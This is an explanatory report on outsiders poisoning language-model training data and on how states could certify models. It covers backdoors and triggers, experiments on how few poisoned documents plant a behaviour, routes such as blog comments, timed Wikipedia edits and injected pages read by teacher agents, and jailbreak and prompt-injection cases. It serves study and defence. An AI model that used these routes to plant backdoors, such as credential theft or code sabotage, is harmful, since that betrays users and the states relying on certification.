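# Training-data poisoning by outsiders: hidden AI behaviours unknown to the developer, and who answers for them between states

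## What it means for a model to carry a behaviour its developer did not put there

Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in an AI model's training data so that the model learns something its developer does not want. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn mostly from text that developers collect from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. An outsider may therefore be able to plant a hidden behaviour in a model without access to the developer's computers. This is a security problem for the developer, and it becomes a diplomatic problem when one government vouches for the model to another. Even if the first government does so in good faith, the model may have a hidden behaviour that neither government can see.

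### How text becomes behaviour

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to calculate how a given text is likely to continue. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer's software gives the model a passage, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text and has picked up many facts, styles and habits, but does not yet behave like an assistant.

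In post-training, the developer first trains the base model on worked examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The developer then usually moves to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training strengthens whatever tends to score well. The score may reflect which of two answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, whether the answer passes an automatic check. Post-training also includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and the training that makes a model into an agent, able to run commands and edit files as well as write.

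Nobody ever writes the behaviour down. In ordinary software, a security tool can flag an altered piece of code, but a poisoned training example is absorbed into the model's weights and leaves no obvious trace there (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026, *AI Integrity*). The developer also cannot read all the training data beforehand. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. A person reading 300 tokens a minute without sleep would need about 70,000 years to read that much.

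### Where outsiders' text comes in

Pretraining gives outsiders the most opportunity to insert text into a model's training data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that pretraining text includes personal websites and blog posts, and that anyone can therefore publish something that might end up in a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) deals with text that outsiders add to websites they don't own, using the features many sites provide for public contributions. Developers filter the data they gather, and much of any outsider's text presumably never reaches the model.

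Banerjee and Aarne hold that poisoning post-training data generally takes an insider, because most of that data is private, but they allow exceptions. If a developer trains on users' ratings, a group could keep approving bad answers until, over time, the model shifted towards giving them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, mention that an adversary might infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, though they add that researchers know less about how feasible this is. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats every stage of post-training as a separate opening for attack, each with its own possible attacker.

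Some developers do no pretraining. They start from a model that somebody else has trained, and they may inherit any behaviour it carries, whether its maker or an outsider put it there. This is awkward for a government because the text that caused the behaviour may have entered the model in another country, before the government's own developers began work.

### Backdoors, triggers and planted behaviours

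Poisoning requires intent, so a spammer whose junk happens to end up in a training set is not a poisoner. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) sorts attacks by aim: some degrade a model's overall performance, some distort its answers on chosen subjects, and some install a backdoor. General damage tends to show up in performance tests. Banerjee and Aarne observe that an evaluator need only keep asking political questions to find a consistent political slant.

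A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. The trigger can be a string of characters, a topic, a file path or a date. An evaluator who does not know the trigger will probably test the model without it and see nothing wrong, which is why Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor.

If the trigger is an odd string that nobody types by chance, the attacker has to poison the training data and later get the string into the finished model's input. NIST, writing about older predictive systems, described backdoor attacks as the only kind in the literature that required control of both the training data and the input. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the second step is not always necessary. One of its triggers was a family of ordinary-looking file paths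 that would occur naturally on a particular company's machines, so the victim's own request sets off the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, replacing up to 0.1% of it with poison, and then turned each model into a command-line agent using clean post-training data. The usual measure of such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. For the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, it was 92.7% with the file-path trigger and 10.5% with a rare string. However, each test allowed 32 attempts and counted as a success if any of them produced the attacker's command. The rate for a single attempt can only be lower. Hu and colleagues defend the generous count by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is fair for an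 agent with many users, but less so for one that does a single job under supervision. On a standard set of ordinary requests without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in 0.0% of samples.

A planted behaviour is a disposition that someone other than the developer has put into a model without the developer's knowledge. The term overlaps with "backdoor", but researchers build backdoors into their own models to study them, and those are not planted. An outsider might also plant a slant that needs no trigger, which would not be a backdoor. The problem for a certificate is a planted backdoor, because the developer did not put it there and sees no symptom of it.

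### What poisoning by an outsider is not

Hostile text can also reach a model after training. A working assistant receives web pages and documents through the same channel as its instructions, so an instruction hidden in a page may take over the task. This is called indirect prompt injection. It doesn't change the model's weights, and the behaviour stops once the model can no longer reach the page. People who follow the field still confuse it with data poisoning. When a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator got Qwen, a Chinese chatbot, to produce obscene song lyrics, some observers spoke of poisoned training data. The Stack quoted Vitaly Simonovich, a threat researcher at Cato Networks, who classed it as indirect prompt injection because Pliny had seeded a key phrase online and the model's search tool had followed it to Pliny's own page.

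Banerjee and Aarne describe another Pliny case, involving the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, as genuine poisoning. In their account, R1 trained on public code repositories in which Pliny had placed malicious text, and users could afterwards get past the model's safeguards. The two cases look much alike to a user, because in each the user enters a phrase and the safeguards fail. One way to tell them apart would be to switch off the search tool, because a backdoor is in the model's weights and works without search.

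Someone who breaks into the developer's storage can alter the model's weights directly instead of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne are not very worried about crude edits, which the developer can detect by checking saved copies and training logs. They worry more that an attacker will train a poisoned model elsewhere and swap it for the legitimate one. To detect a swap, they favour a checksum, a short number computed from the whole file, because a substituted file gives a different number. A checksum does not help against poisoned training text, because the poisoned model is the file the developer made.

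An insider has access that an outsider lacks. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported that ByteDance had confirmed dismissing a junior employee over alleged interference with the training of its models. The allegation concerned one person acting maliciously. An engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service, or carrying out the wishes of the company's own government, would instead be an insider acting on orders. Such a person could study the developer's filters and shape the data to pass them. More importantly, someone inside the company would know about the hidden behaviour, and a government that gave the orders and then certified the model as clean would be lying.

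Models can also develop harmful behaviours that nobody intended. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers politically sensitive. Lawfare notes that Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so the model's political caution may well result from the state's instructions. But CrowdStrike's researchers, quoted by Cybersecurity Help, thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. They suggested that it had come to associate certain words with negative characteristics and so responded badly when they appeared. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this kind of effect, in which training in a narrow domain leads to bad behaviour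 elsewhere.

That explanation is a conjecture, but it points to a real difficulty. A tester who could see only the model's answers would find that a fault follows a certain cue and that the model works normally the rest of the time. A backdoor looks the same, so the tester could not tell from the answers whether anyone intended the fault.

### States A and B, and Party X

Suppose that a company in State A trains a model partly on web text. State B would like to use the model in its ministries and asks A to certify that it has no hidden behaviour of certain listed kinds, such as inserting weaknesses into code when its input indicates that the work is for B's government. The company tests the model, A's officials review the tests, nobody finds anything, and A signs. A is the certifying state, and B, which acts on the certificate, is the relying state. But before the model was trained, an outsider,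 Party X, had written documents and left them on the public web, where the company's crawler collected them. Training on those documents gave the model the code-weakening behaviour, so the certificate is false even though A signed it sincerely.

X, the party that plants the behaviour, may be a third state or a private group. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a rather similar sabotage of American code in a scenario set in 2028, but their attackers also break into the company to learn how its filters work, which X does not do. The experiment by Hu and colleagues is a closer match. Their attacker can only add text to the pretraining data and does not know the model's design, its later training or how the company will deploy it. However, their agents were small, and the researchers mixed the poison into the training data themselves instead of leaving it on the web for a crawler to collect. Hershkovitz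 calls attacks of this sort on deployed language models "largely theoretical" for now, but also maintains that a poisoned model could pass every routine check and "receive full operational certification".

X may not know whether the model carries the behaviour either. An outsider cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne describe the method as "spray and pray". Until X tries the trigger on the released model, perhaps no one knows that A's certificate is false.

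A government that deceives another usually knows the truth. A state that declares how many missiles it has knows the number, so inspectors and defectors can expose any gap between what it knows and what it has declared. A has declared what it believes, so there is no such gap. B could question every engineer under oath, read the company's mail and offer rewards to whistleblowers, and it would have better reasons to trust A, but the certificate would still be false. Penalties for false declarations do not help much either, because they deter lying and A is not lying. At most they will make A search harder before it signs, or decline to sign. Access for inspectors could still be worth having, since they might find in the training data what the company missed. But they would then be looking for X's tampering instead of checking A's honesty, and inspectors who are good at one may not be good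 at the other.

If the behaviour is discovered, A will say that an outsider poisoned its model. A would say the same if it had planted the behaviour itself. It could even do so by posting the poisoned text on the public web for the company's crawler to collect, so that the training records would support its claim. B therefore has less reason to believe A even when A is telling the truth. If X wants to set A and B against each other, the dispute itself may be a success for X.

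The plausibility of this scenario depends first on how much text X must place. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor, and who could do what X does depends on whether so few would also be enough for the behaviours on B's list. The text must also get from a web page past the crawler and the filters, and the behaviour must survive post-training. Whether the company could find the behaviour by testing the model or examining its weights directly affects what A may honestly certify. After a discovery, investigators would have to work out who planted the behaviour, and A, B and X (if X is a state) would have to settle who answers for the harm.

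## How many poisoned documents it takes: a number, not a percentage

Experiments now suggest that, at least for simple behaviours, the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. If so, a bigger training set gives the developer no protection, and an outsider such as Party X may need only a few hundred pages. Until late 2025, researchers who studied the poisoning of pretraining data generally assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of it. On that assumption large models look fairly safe, because developers train them on more text and X would have to write proportionally more. For the largest models, that would mean millions of web pages.

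### The older assumption

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data, or a billion tokens in every trillion. The researchers trained models of 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch, then checked which of four attacks still had an effect after post-training. Three were meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The fourth needed no trigger and aimed to make the model favour a particular product or false claim. All but the harmful-request attack had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack worked even with 0.001% of the data poisoned.

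However, these models all trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a 0.1% share of poison was always 100 million tokens. Nobody could tell from the results whether the poison's effect depended on its share of the data or its absolute quantity. Separating the two required changing the amount of clean text while holding the amount of poison fixed.

### Seventy-two training runs

Souly and colleagues did this in October 2025, training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for getting the most out of a computing budget, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. This made 24 combinations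 of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, and they ran each one three times with different random seeds.

The planted behaviour was the gibberish attack from the 2024 experiments, which is fairly harmless. But researchers can measure it in a base model, whereas they can reliably measure behaviours such as writing insecure code only after further training.

The researchers used perplexity to detect gibberish. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a text. Roughly, a perplexity of 50 means that the text was as hard to predict as draws from 50 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and the researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity of the continuations by more than 50. Because this is an average over all the excerpts,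 one lucky result among many attempts could not produce a success.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, and failed at every size with 100. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model given 250 documents began producing gibberish later than the others, and its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the rest. With 500 documents, the curves for the different sizes largely overlap. The two largest models began to change after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have fallen just short of the number needed.

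The older results fit this quite well. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack worked with a million poisoned tokens and had no clear effect with 100,000. The poisoned documents in the newer experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so its attacks failed with 168,000 tokens and succeeded with 420,000, both of which fall between the two earlier figures.

### The arithmetic

Two hundred and fifty documents of 1,680 tokens each contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion in the largest training set. The table compares the 250 documents with the number of the same length that an attacker would need for a 0.1% share.

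| Training text | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 11 trillion tokens | 0.000004% | about 6.5 million |

Under the old assumption, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take about 620 times as many documents as were enough in practice. The last row is only a calculation, based on the estimate that NIST cites for a very large model, because the experiment stopped at 260 billion tokens.

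A document is also an imprecise unit, because it can be any length. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer, and argues that attackers are limited more by access to training sets than by how much text they can produce. Whether one very long page would work as well as 250 ordinary ones depends on why the number of documents matters.

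### Why a count might matter

Training software averages the corrections from a batch of examples and then adjusts the weights once, which is called a gradient step. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. Fifty poisoned examples produce only one such step if they are all in the same batch, but fifty if each is in a different batch.

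The idea came from a second set of experiments, on Pythia, a family of open models whose makers published saved copies from throughout training. The researchers took the version with 6.9 billion weights, resumed pretraining from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Switching language is a better stand-in for a useful attack than producing gibberish, because it changes the output in a particular way instead of just ruining it. They varied the overall share of poison from 0.1% to 5% and measured the attack success rate over all triggered outputs, without picking the best of several attempts. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples had about the same success rate, whatever the share, except that the attack needed more examples when the poison was packed densely into single batches.

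If the hypothesis is right, it explains why clean text matters so little. A few hundred poisoned documents scattered through a huge training set will nearly all land in different batches, so the number of poisoned steps will be close to the number of poisoned documents. The clean steps mostly teach the model other things, although a long run of them did slowly weaken the German backdoor. One enormous page would also help X only if the developer's software split it up and spread the pieces over many batches.

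In a further test, the researchers poisoned Pythia early, midway and almost at the end of its pretraining, at the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Four batches made up entirely of poison were enough each time. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so the four steps used about 4,000 poisoned examples. The Pythia work therefore supports the claim that the amount of clean data hardly affects the number of poisoned examples required, but it does not support 250 as a general figure. The researchers leave the gradient-step hypothesis for further investigation.

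### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which uses much smaller training sets. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. When the trigger was meant to make the model switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed in over 80% of triggered answers at every training-set size. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

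They also fitted curves to these results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, with n examples in total and β poisoned ones, the fitted success rate is (2/n)^(0.9^β). Fixing the success rate at s and solving for β gives

β = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/s)] / ln(1/0.9),

which grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, or in other words hardly at all. For an 80% success rate, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises β from about 32 to about 37. Those values lie below the 50 to 90 that the researchers measured, so the curve is a guide to the shape and not to the level, and they warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. The fitted curve for Pythia does not contain the size of the training set at all.

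The learning rate and the order of the examples mattered a good deal more than the amount of clean data. At a sixteenth of the highest learning rate, it took 90 poisoned examples to poison GPT-3.5-turbo instead of 20, as one would expect if the effect depends on the total change those examples make to the weights. When all of Llama's poisoned examples came first, the clean ones that followed eventually removed nearly all of the effect. The rule that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their percentage, therefore applies to poison spread evenly through training, which is also the most likely arrangement when an attacker cannot control the order.

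### Tests from 2026

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fine-tuning test with a more dangerous behaviour. Their backdoored agent does its assigned work but, when the trigger is present, also runs a hidden command that steals the user's credentials. In 161 runs on a model with 4 billion weights, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They generated one response to each triggered conversation and counted the backdoor as installed if at least 90% of those responses included the command. The backdoor never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, but it often installed with about 1,000 or more.

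This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the evidence is limited because the number of clean examples ranged only from 795 to 3,181. Near the threshold, an attacker also can't be sure of getting a backdoor, because the result depends heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training error, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

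Clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. When at least half the examples were clean, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor ran the command on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When most were poisoned, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data sometimes made a backdoor stronger. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests containing a trigger. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists, written in reply to requests without the trigger, to the training data, the copy gave 72% of its answers to triggered questions in German.

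Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the trigger with the number task, so nothing in them shows which of the two the German goes with, and training tends to tie it to the task. Clean examples of the same task help by showing it without the trigger or the German. A minimum amount of poison was still necessary. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect, and most of a web-scale training set would be unrelated to X's documents, so the finding may not carry over to pretraining. It still casts doubt on the idea that clean data simply dilutes poison.

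The poisoned share of the training data is still the right measure for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse a model gets at predicting ordinary text when part of its pretraining data is corrupt. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Unlike someone planting a backdoor, someone who wants to make a model worse in general therefore has to add more poisoned data as the training set grows.

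### Does poisoning get easier as models grow?

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as training sets grow, because a larger set gives an attacker more places to put text while the number of documents needed stays nearly the same. This gives State A reason to worry only if the number is constant across the range researchers have tested, stays constant for far larger models, and is also constant for behaviours more serious than gibberish.

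There is good evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant within the tested range. One weakness is that the main pretraining runs increased model size and the amount of text together. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, and extra clean text may weaken the poison, so the two effects could partly cancel. The runs with half and twice the text are evidence against a large effect from clean data, but only for the two smaller models and only up to 40 tokens per weight. Developers can train well beyond that ratio. Zhang and colleagues describe their 100 billion tokens as about 5% of the full training run of OLMo, an open model, which implies nearly 300 tokens per weight for its 7-billion-weight version. It is an open question whether 250 documents would be enough at that ratio.

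For much larger models, the evidence is indirect. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights on sets of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned. The sets were all the same size, so the amount of clean data could not explain differences between the models. Larger models generally picked up more of the harmful behaviour. This trend was statistically significant for compliance with harmful requests and for political bias, but not for a backdoor that made models write insecure code. In one model family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models picked up less of the harmful behaviour.

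*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) had already reported that, with 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion weights misclassified text more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues note that the largest model in that paper, with 11 billion weights, was the least susceptible to a different attack, which aimed to make models produce useless output. Hu and colleagues found that attacks on their small agents succeeded more often as the agents got larger.

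*ToxScreen* (2026) found a much less consistent pattern. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of a model's answers took hold in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion weights but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. Another, which caused misclassification, worked at most sizes, including 70 billion, but hardly at all in Llama-3.1-8B. So there is little reason to expect size alone to protect a model, but also too little evidence to say that 250 documents would be enough at a hundred times the size. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 250-document experiment, says it is unclear how far the trend will hold.

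The weakest step in the argument is extending the result from gibberish to serious behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. The number needed could be constant without being that small. The fine-tuning results on credential-stealing agents suggest a constant number, but it is about 1,000 examples. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes backdoored coding agents that never carried out the attack on tasks unlike those in their training until poison exceeded 10% of the data. A higher share normally also means more poisoned examples, so this may be another case where the number needed is large.

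Hu and colleagues tried to plant a command-running backdoor during pretraining. With 250 poisoned documents, they found no sign of it at any of three model sizes, even with 32 attempts at each test prompt. Their 92.7% result took roughly 500,000 documents. They tested the agents after post-training, so a smaller number of documents may have had some effect that post-training removed. Results also varied between model sizes when the number of documents was the same. With 50,000 documents and a rare-string trigger, the success rate in 32 attempts was 0.6% for the small model, 20.8% for the medium one and 0.8% for the large one. These were single runs, and the results are far too noisy to settle whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data.

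There is even less evidence on the code-weakening behaviour from State B's list. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command and leave open whether an attacker could plant sabotage that adapts to each piece of software. Bowen and colleagues tried an insecure-code backdoor, which is closer to what B fears. Most of the GPT models they fine-tuned did not learn it, though GPT-4o mini partly did at the highest dose, 100 examples. That may have been too few, since the credential-stealing agents needed at least 750. X might need a few hundred documents or several hundred thousand to sabotage B's code. Writing them need not be the obstacle in either case, since a language model can do it, as one did for Hu and colleagues.

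## How an outsider's text reaches a training set, and who has reason to put it there

In all the experiments described so far, the researchers mixed the poison into the training data themselves. Party X cannot do that. X can publish a page, but a crawler must find it, the developer's software must keep the poisoned part when it turns the page into plain text, and that text must pass filters that discard most of what the crawler collected. To get 250 documents into a training set, X may have to place many thousands on the web.

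### Expired domains and timed edits

For years, researchers studied what an attacker could do with a poisoned training set without asking how the attacker would poison it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identified two ways to do so.

The first concerned collections of captioned images. For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, compilers often publish only the images' web addresses and captions. Each developer then downloads the images, sometimes long afterwards. In the meantime some of the domain names expire, and anyone who buys one can put a different image at the old address. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two popular collections, or about 40,000 images in the smaller one.

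The second way in was Wikipedia. Developers often train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the snapshot software copies the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore work out, to the minute, when it would reach a given article, and change the article just beforehand. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot would keep the malicious version. (The $60 is the price of the domains and has nothing to do with Wikipedia.)

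After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten image collections they had studied added checks that show whether an image has changed. Buying old domains is less useful against language models, which learn largely from archives that keep their own copies of web pages.

The Wikipedia attack might still suit X. Victoria Graf and colleagues play it down in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* because Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. But even a source that small is big enough if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. A better reason for doubt is that editors would probably notice several hundred malicious edits made just before the snapshot.

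### From a comment section to a training set

Graf and colleagues studied poisoning through comments posted on other people's websites, which requires no purchases or careful timing. Their attacker is an ordinary web user with software that posts automatically, much as propagandists run networks of fake accounts. This attacker does not know which pages a developer will collect and has no access to the developer's systems.

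They split the chance that a poisoned comment ends up in the training data into three parts:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first part, they took 181,857 pages from a late-2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in several open training sets. Their software detected comments on 3.4% of the pages. For the second, they replaced existing comments in the stored pages with poisoned ones (questions and answers averaging 37.5 words), then ran the program that Dolma 3's makers use to extract plain text from web pages. It kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. Finally, they put the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters. The first applies simple rules on things such as length and repetition, the second checks for English, and the third scores writing quality.

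| Step | Share that gets through | Share of all sampled pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together pass about 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and overall about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tries end up in the training set. An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents in. Graf and colleagues consider this well within the reach of automated commenting.

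The figure of 190,000 includes pages that have no comments, and an attacker whose software skips those pages needs far fewer posts. About 4% of the comments that get onto a page survive extraction and filtering, so 250 surviving comments would take about 6,300 successful posts.

On the other hand, a stranger may not be able to post on all of the 3.4% of pages where the researchers detected comments. To avoid doing harm, the researchers did not test this on live websites. They posted without trouble to private copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the comment pages they found, but these copies used the default settings, and real sites may have moderators and spam filters. In a separate count of comment pages, only 23% accepted comments from people without an account. If X could use only those, the overall rate would fall to about 0.03%, and X would have to try about 820,000 pages.

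The sample also consists of pages that the crawler had already visited, whereas X would have to guess where it will go next. These are also the filters of one open project, and a commercial developer may filter more strictly or remove comments altogether. However, a comment that stays up may get another chance of reaching a training set each time a crawler returns. Graf and colleagues also point out that it may be easier to flood the web in a language with little online text, which should worry states that train models in their own languages.

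The wording of a poisoned comment seems to make little difference to whether it passes the filters. The researchers had another language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, and the share that passed did not rise significantly. Genuine comments passed 7.2% of the time, which is not much better than the poisoned ones. This is probably because the filters score the whole page, most of which someone else wrote. X would therefore gain more from choosing its pages carefully than from improving its wording.

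### Whether 250 comments would be enough

The calculation's target of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose documents were much longer than comments. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens of poison, well below the 168,000 that failed in their experiment. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned text. If so, short comments might work as well as long documents, but nobody has shown that they do, and a comment also shares its page with a lot of innocent text.

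Graf and colleagues did train models on text in the style of their comments, but they were trying to create a bias that needed no trigger. The poison favoured one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then checked how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Without poison, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, did so in 52.5% of comparisons. When poison made up 0.001% of its training tokens, this rose to 63.7%, although later instruction training removed most of the effect.

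That model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the smallest dose came to roughly 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments. At a survival rate of 4%, X would have to post over 250,000 comments. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents to plant their command-running backdoor, which at the same survival rate would take more than 12 million posts. A campaign of 6,300 comments might well pass for ordinary spam, but one of 12 million would be hard to miss. Whether X's plan is feasible therefore depends heavily on how many documents a serious behaviour requires, the uncertain figure from the previous section.

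### Why advertisements fail, and what rewriting removes

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements almost never reach the training text, even though an advertising network will put a stranger's text on thousands of websites for a fee. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it and does not run the scripts that fetch advertisements. Among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

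Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the researchers revisited 10,000 of the pages with one that does. Most of the slots now filled, but about three quarters held a separate frame whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Only 5.6% contained readable text, all of it Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray computer code rather than anything an advertiser had written. The networks use these frames to keep advertisements separate from the pages that carry them, which unintentionally protects training data too.

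Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on poisoned pages that had passed the filters, using GPT-4o mini to paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia. Random gibberish survived in 1.2% of the documents, and word-for-word repetition of a question in 1.0%. In poison meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70% of cases, but the odd trigger string survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

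Rewriting therefore works well against the kind of trigger that researchers most often use, and much less well against ordinary prose. This matters for the code-weakening behaviour on State B's list, whose trigger would be a subject (work for B's government) that a paraphrase would probably keep. But the test measured only whether a claim was still there after paraphrasing, not whether the paraphrased document could still teach a model to connect a subject with a behaviour.

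### Routes that open after pretraining

Post-training data is mostly private, but much of it comes from outside the company. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways an outsider could poison such data, using agents that carry out tasks for a user. The planted behaviour was to send the user's private information to an outside server.

In one test, the attacker poses as a supplier of training examples. The researchers added poisoned examples to 4,000 clean ones from a simulated retail business and ran the resulting agent through 115 test tasks three times. The agent never leaked anything with 40 poisoned examples, but it leaked in 1% of tasks with 80 and in 97% with 100. A dishonest contractor could supply 100 examples in a single delivery, but it would have to win the contract first, and the developer would know its name.

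Another of their routes suits an outsider better. Developers increasingly train agents on records of a stronger "teacher" model using websites, because this is cheaper than paying people to demonstrate the tasks. If the teacher visits a page with a hidden instruction and follows it, the record may become a training example. Boisvert and colleagues simulated this with about 54,000 training examples, 1,242 of them poisoned. Before this training, the hidden instruction worked on the student model in 41% of tasks. Afterwards, it worked in about 92%, over two runs of 165 tasks. In the retail setting, the rate rose from 17% to 100%.

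A prompt injection normally stops affecting a model when the model leaves the page, but it can have a lasting effect if it happens while a developer is collecting training data. X would need no contact with the developer. But the researchers controlled how often the teacher visited a poisoned page, while on the open web X would have to guess which pages the teacher would visit. The trigger they used was the hidden instruction itself, so X would also have to put the same text in front of the finished agent.

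Developers also share datasets and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned versions of either can let an attacker run code remotely through a coding agent. An attacker can also edit a checkpoint's weights directly. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, though advanced AI agents can spot such edits. This is not data poisoning, but a developer who downloads the file is in much the same position.

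The same risk arises when a company in State A builds on a foreign open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The foreign developer, or a government that controls it, could plant a backdoor before release. The developer would avoid most of the guesswork that X faces, because it controls all the training data and can test the trigger before publishing the model. Boisvert and colleagues found that a backdoor of this kind can remain after further training on clean data, although they used very heavy doses of poison to plant it. The drawback for the attacker is that the developer, whose name is on the model, would be the first suspect in any investigation.

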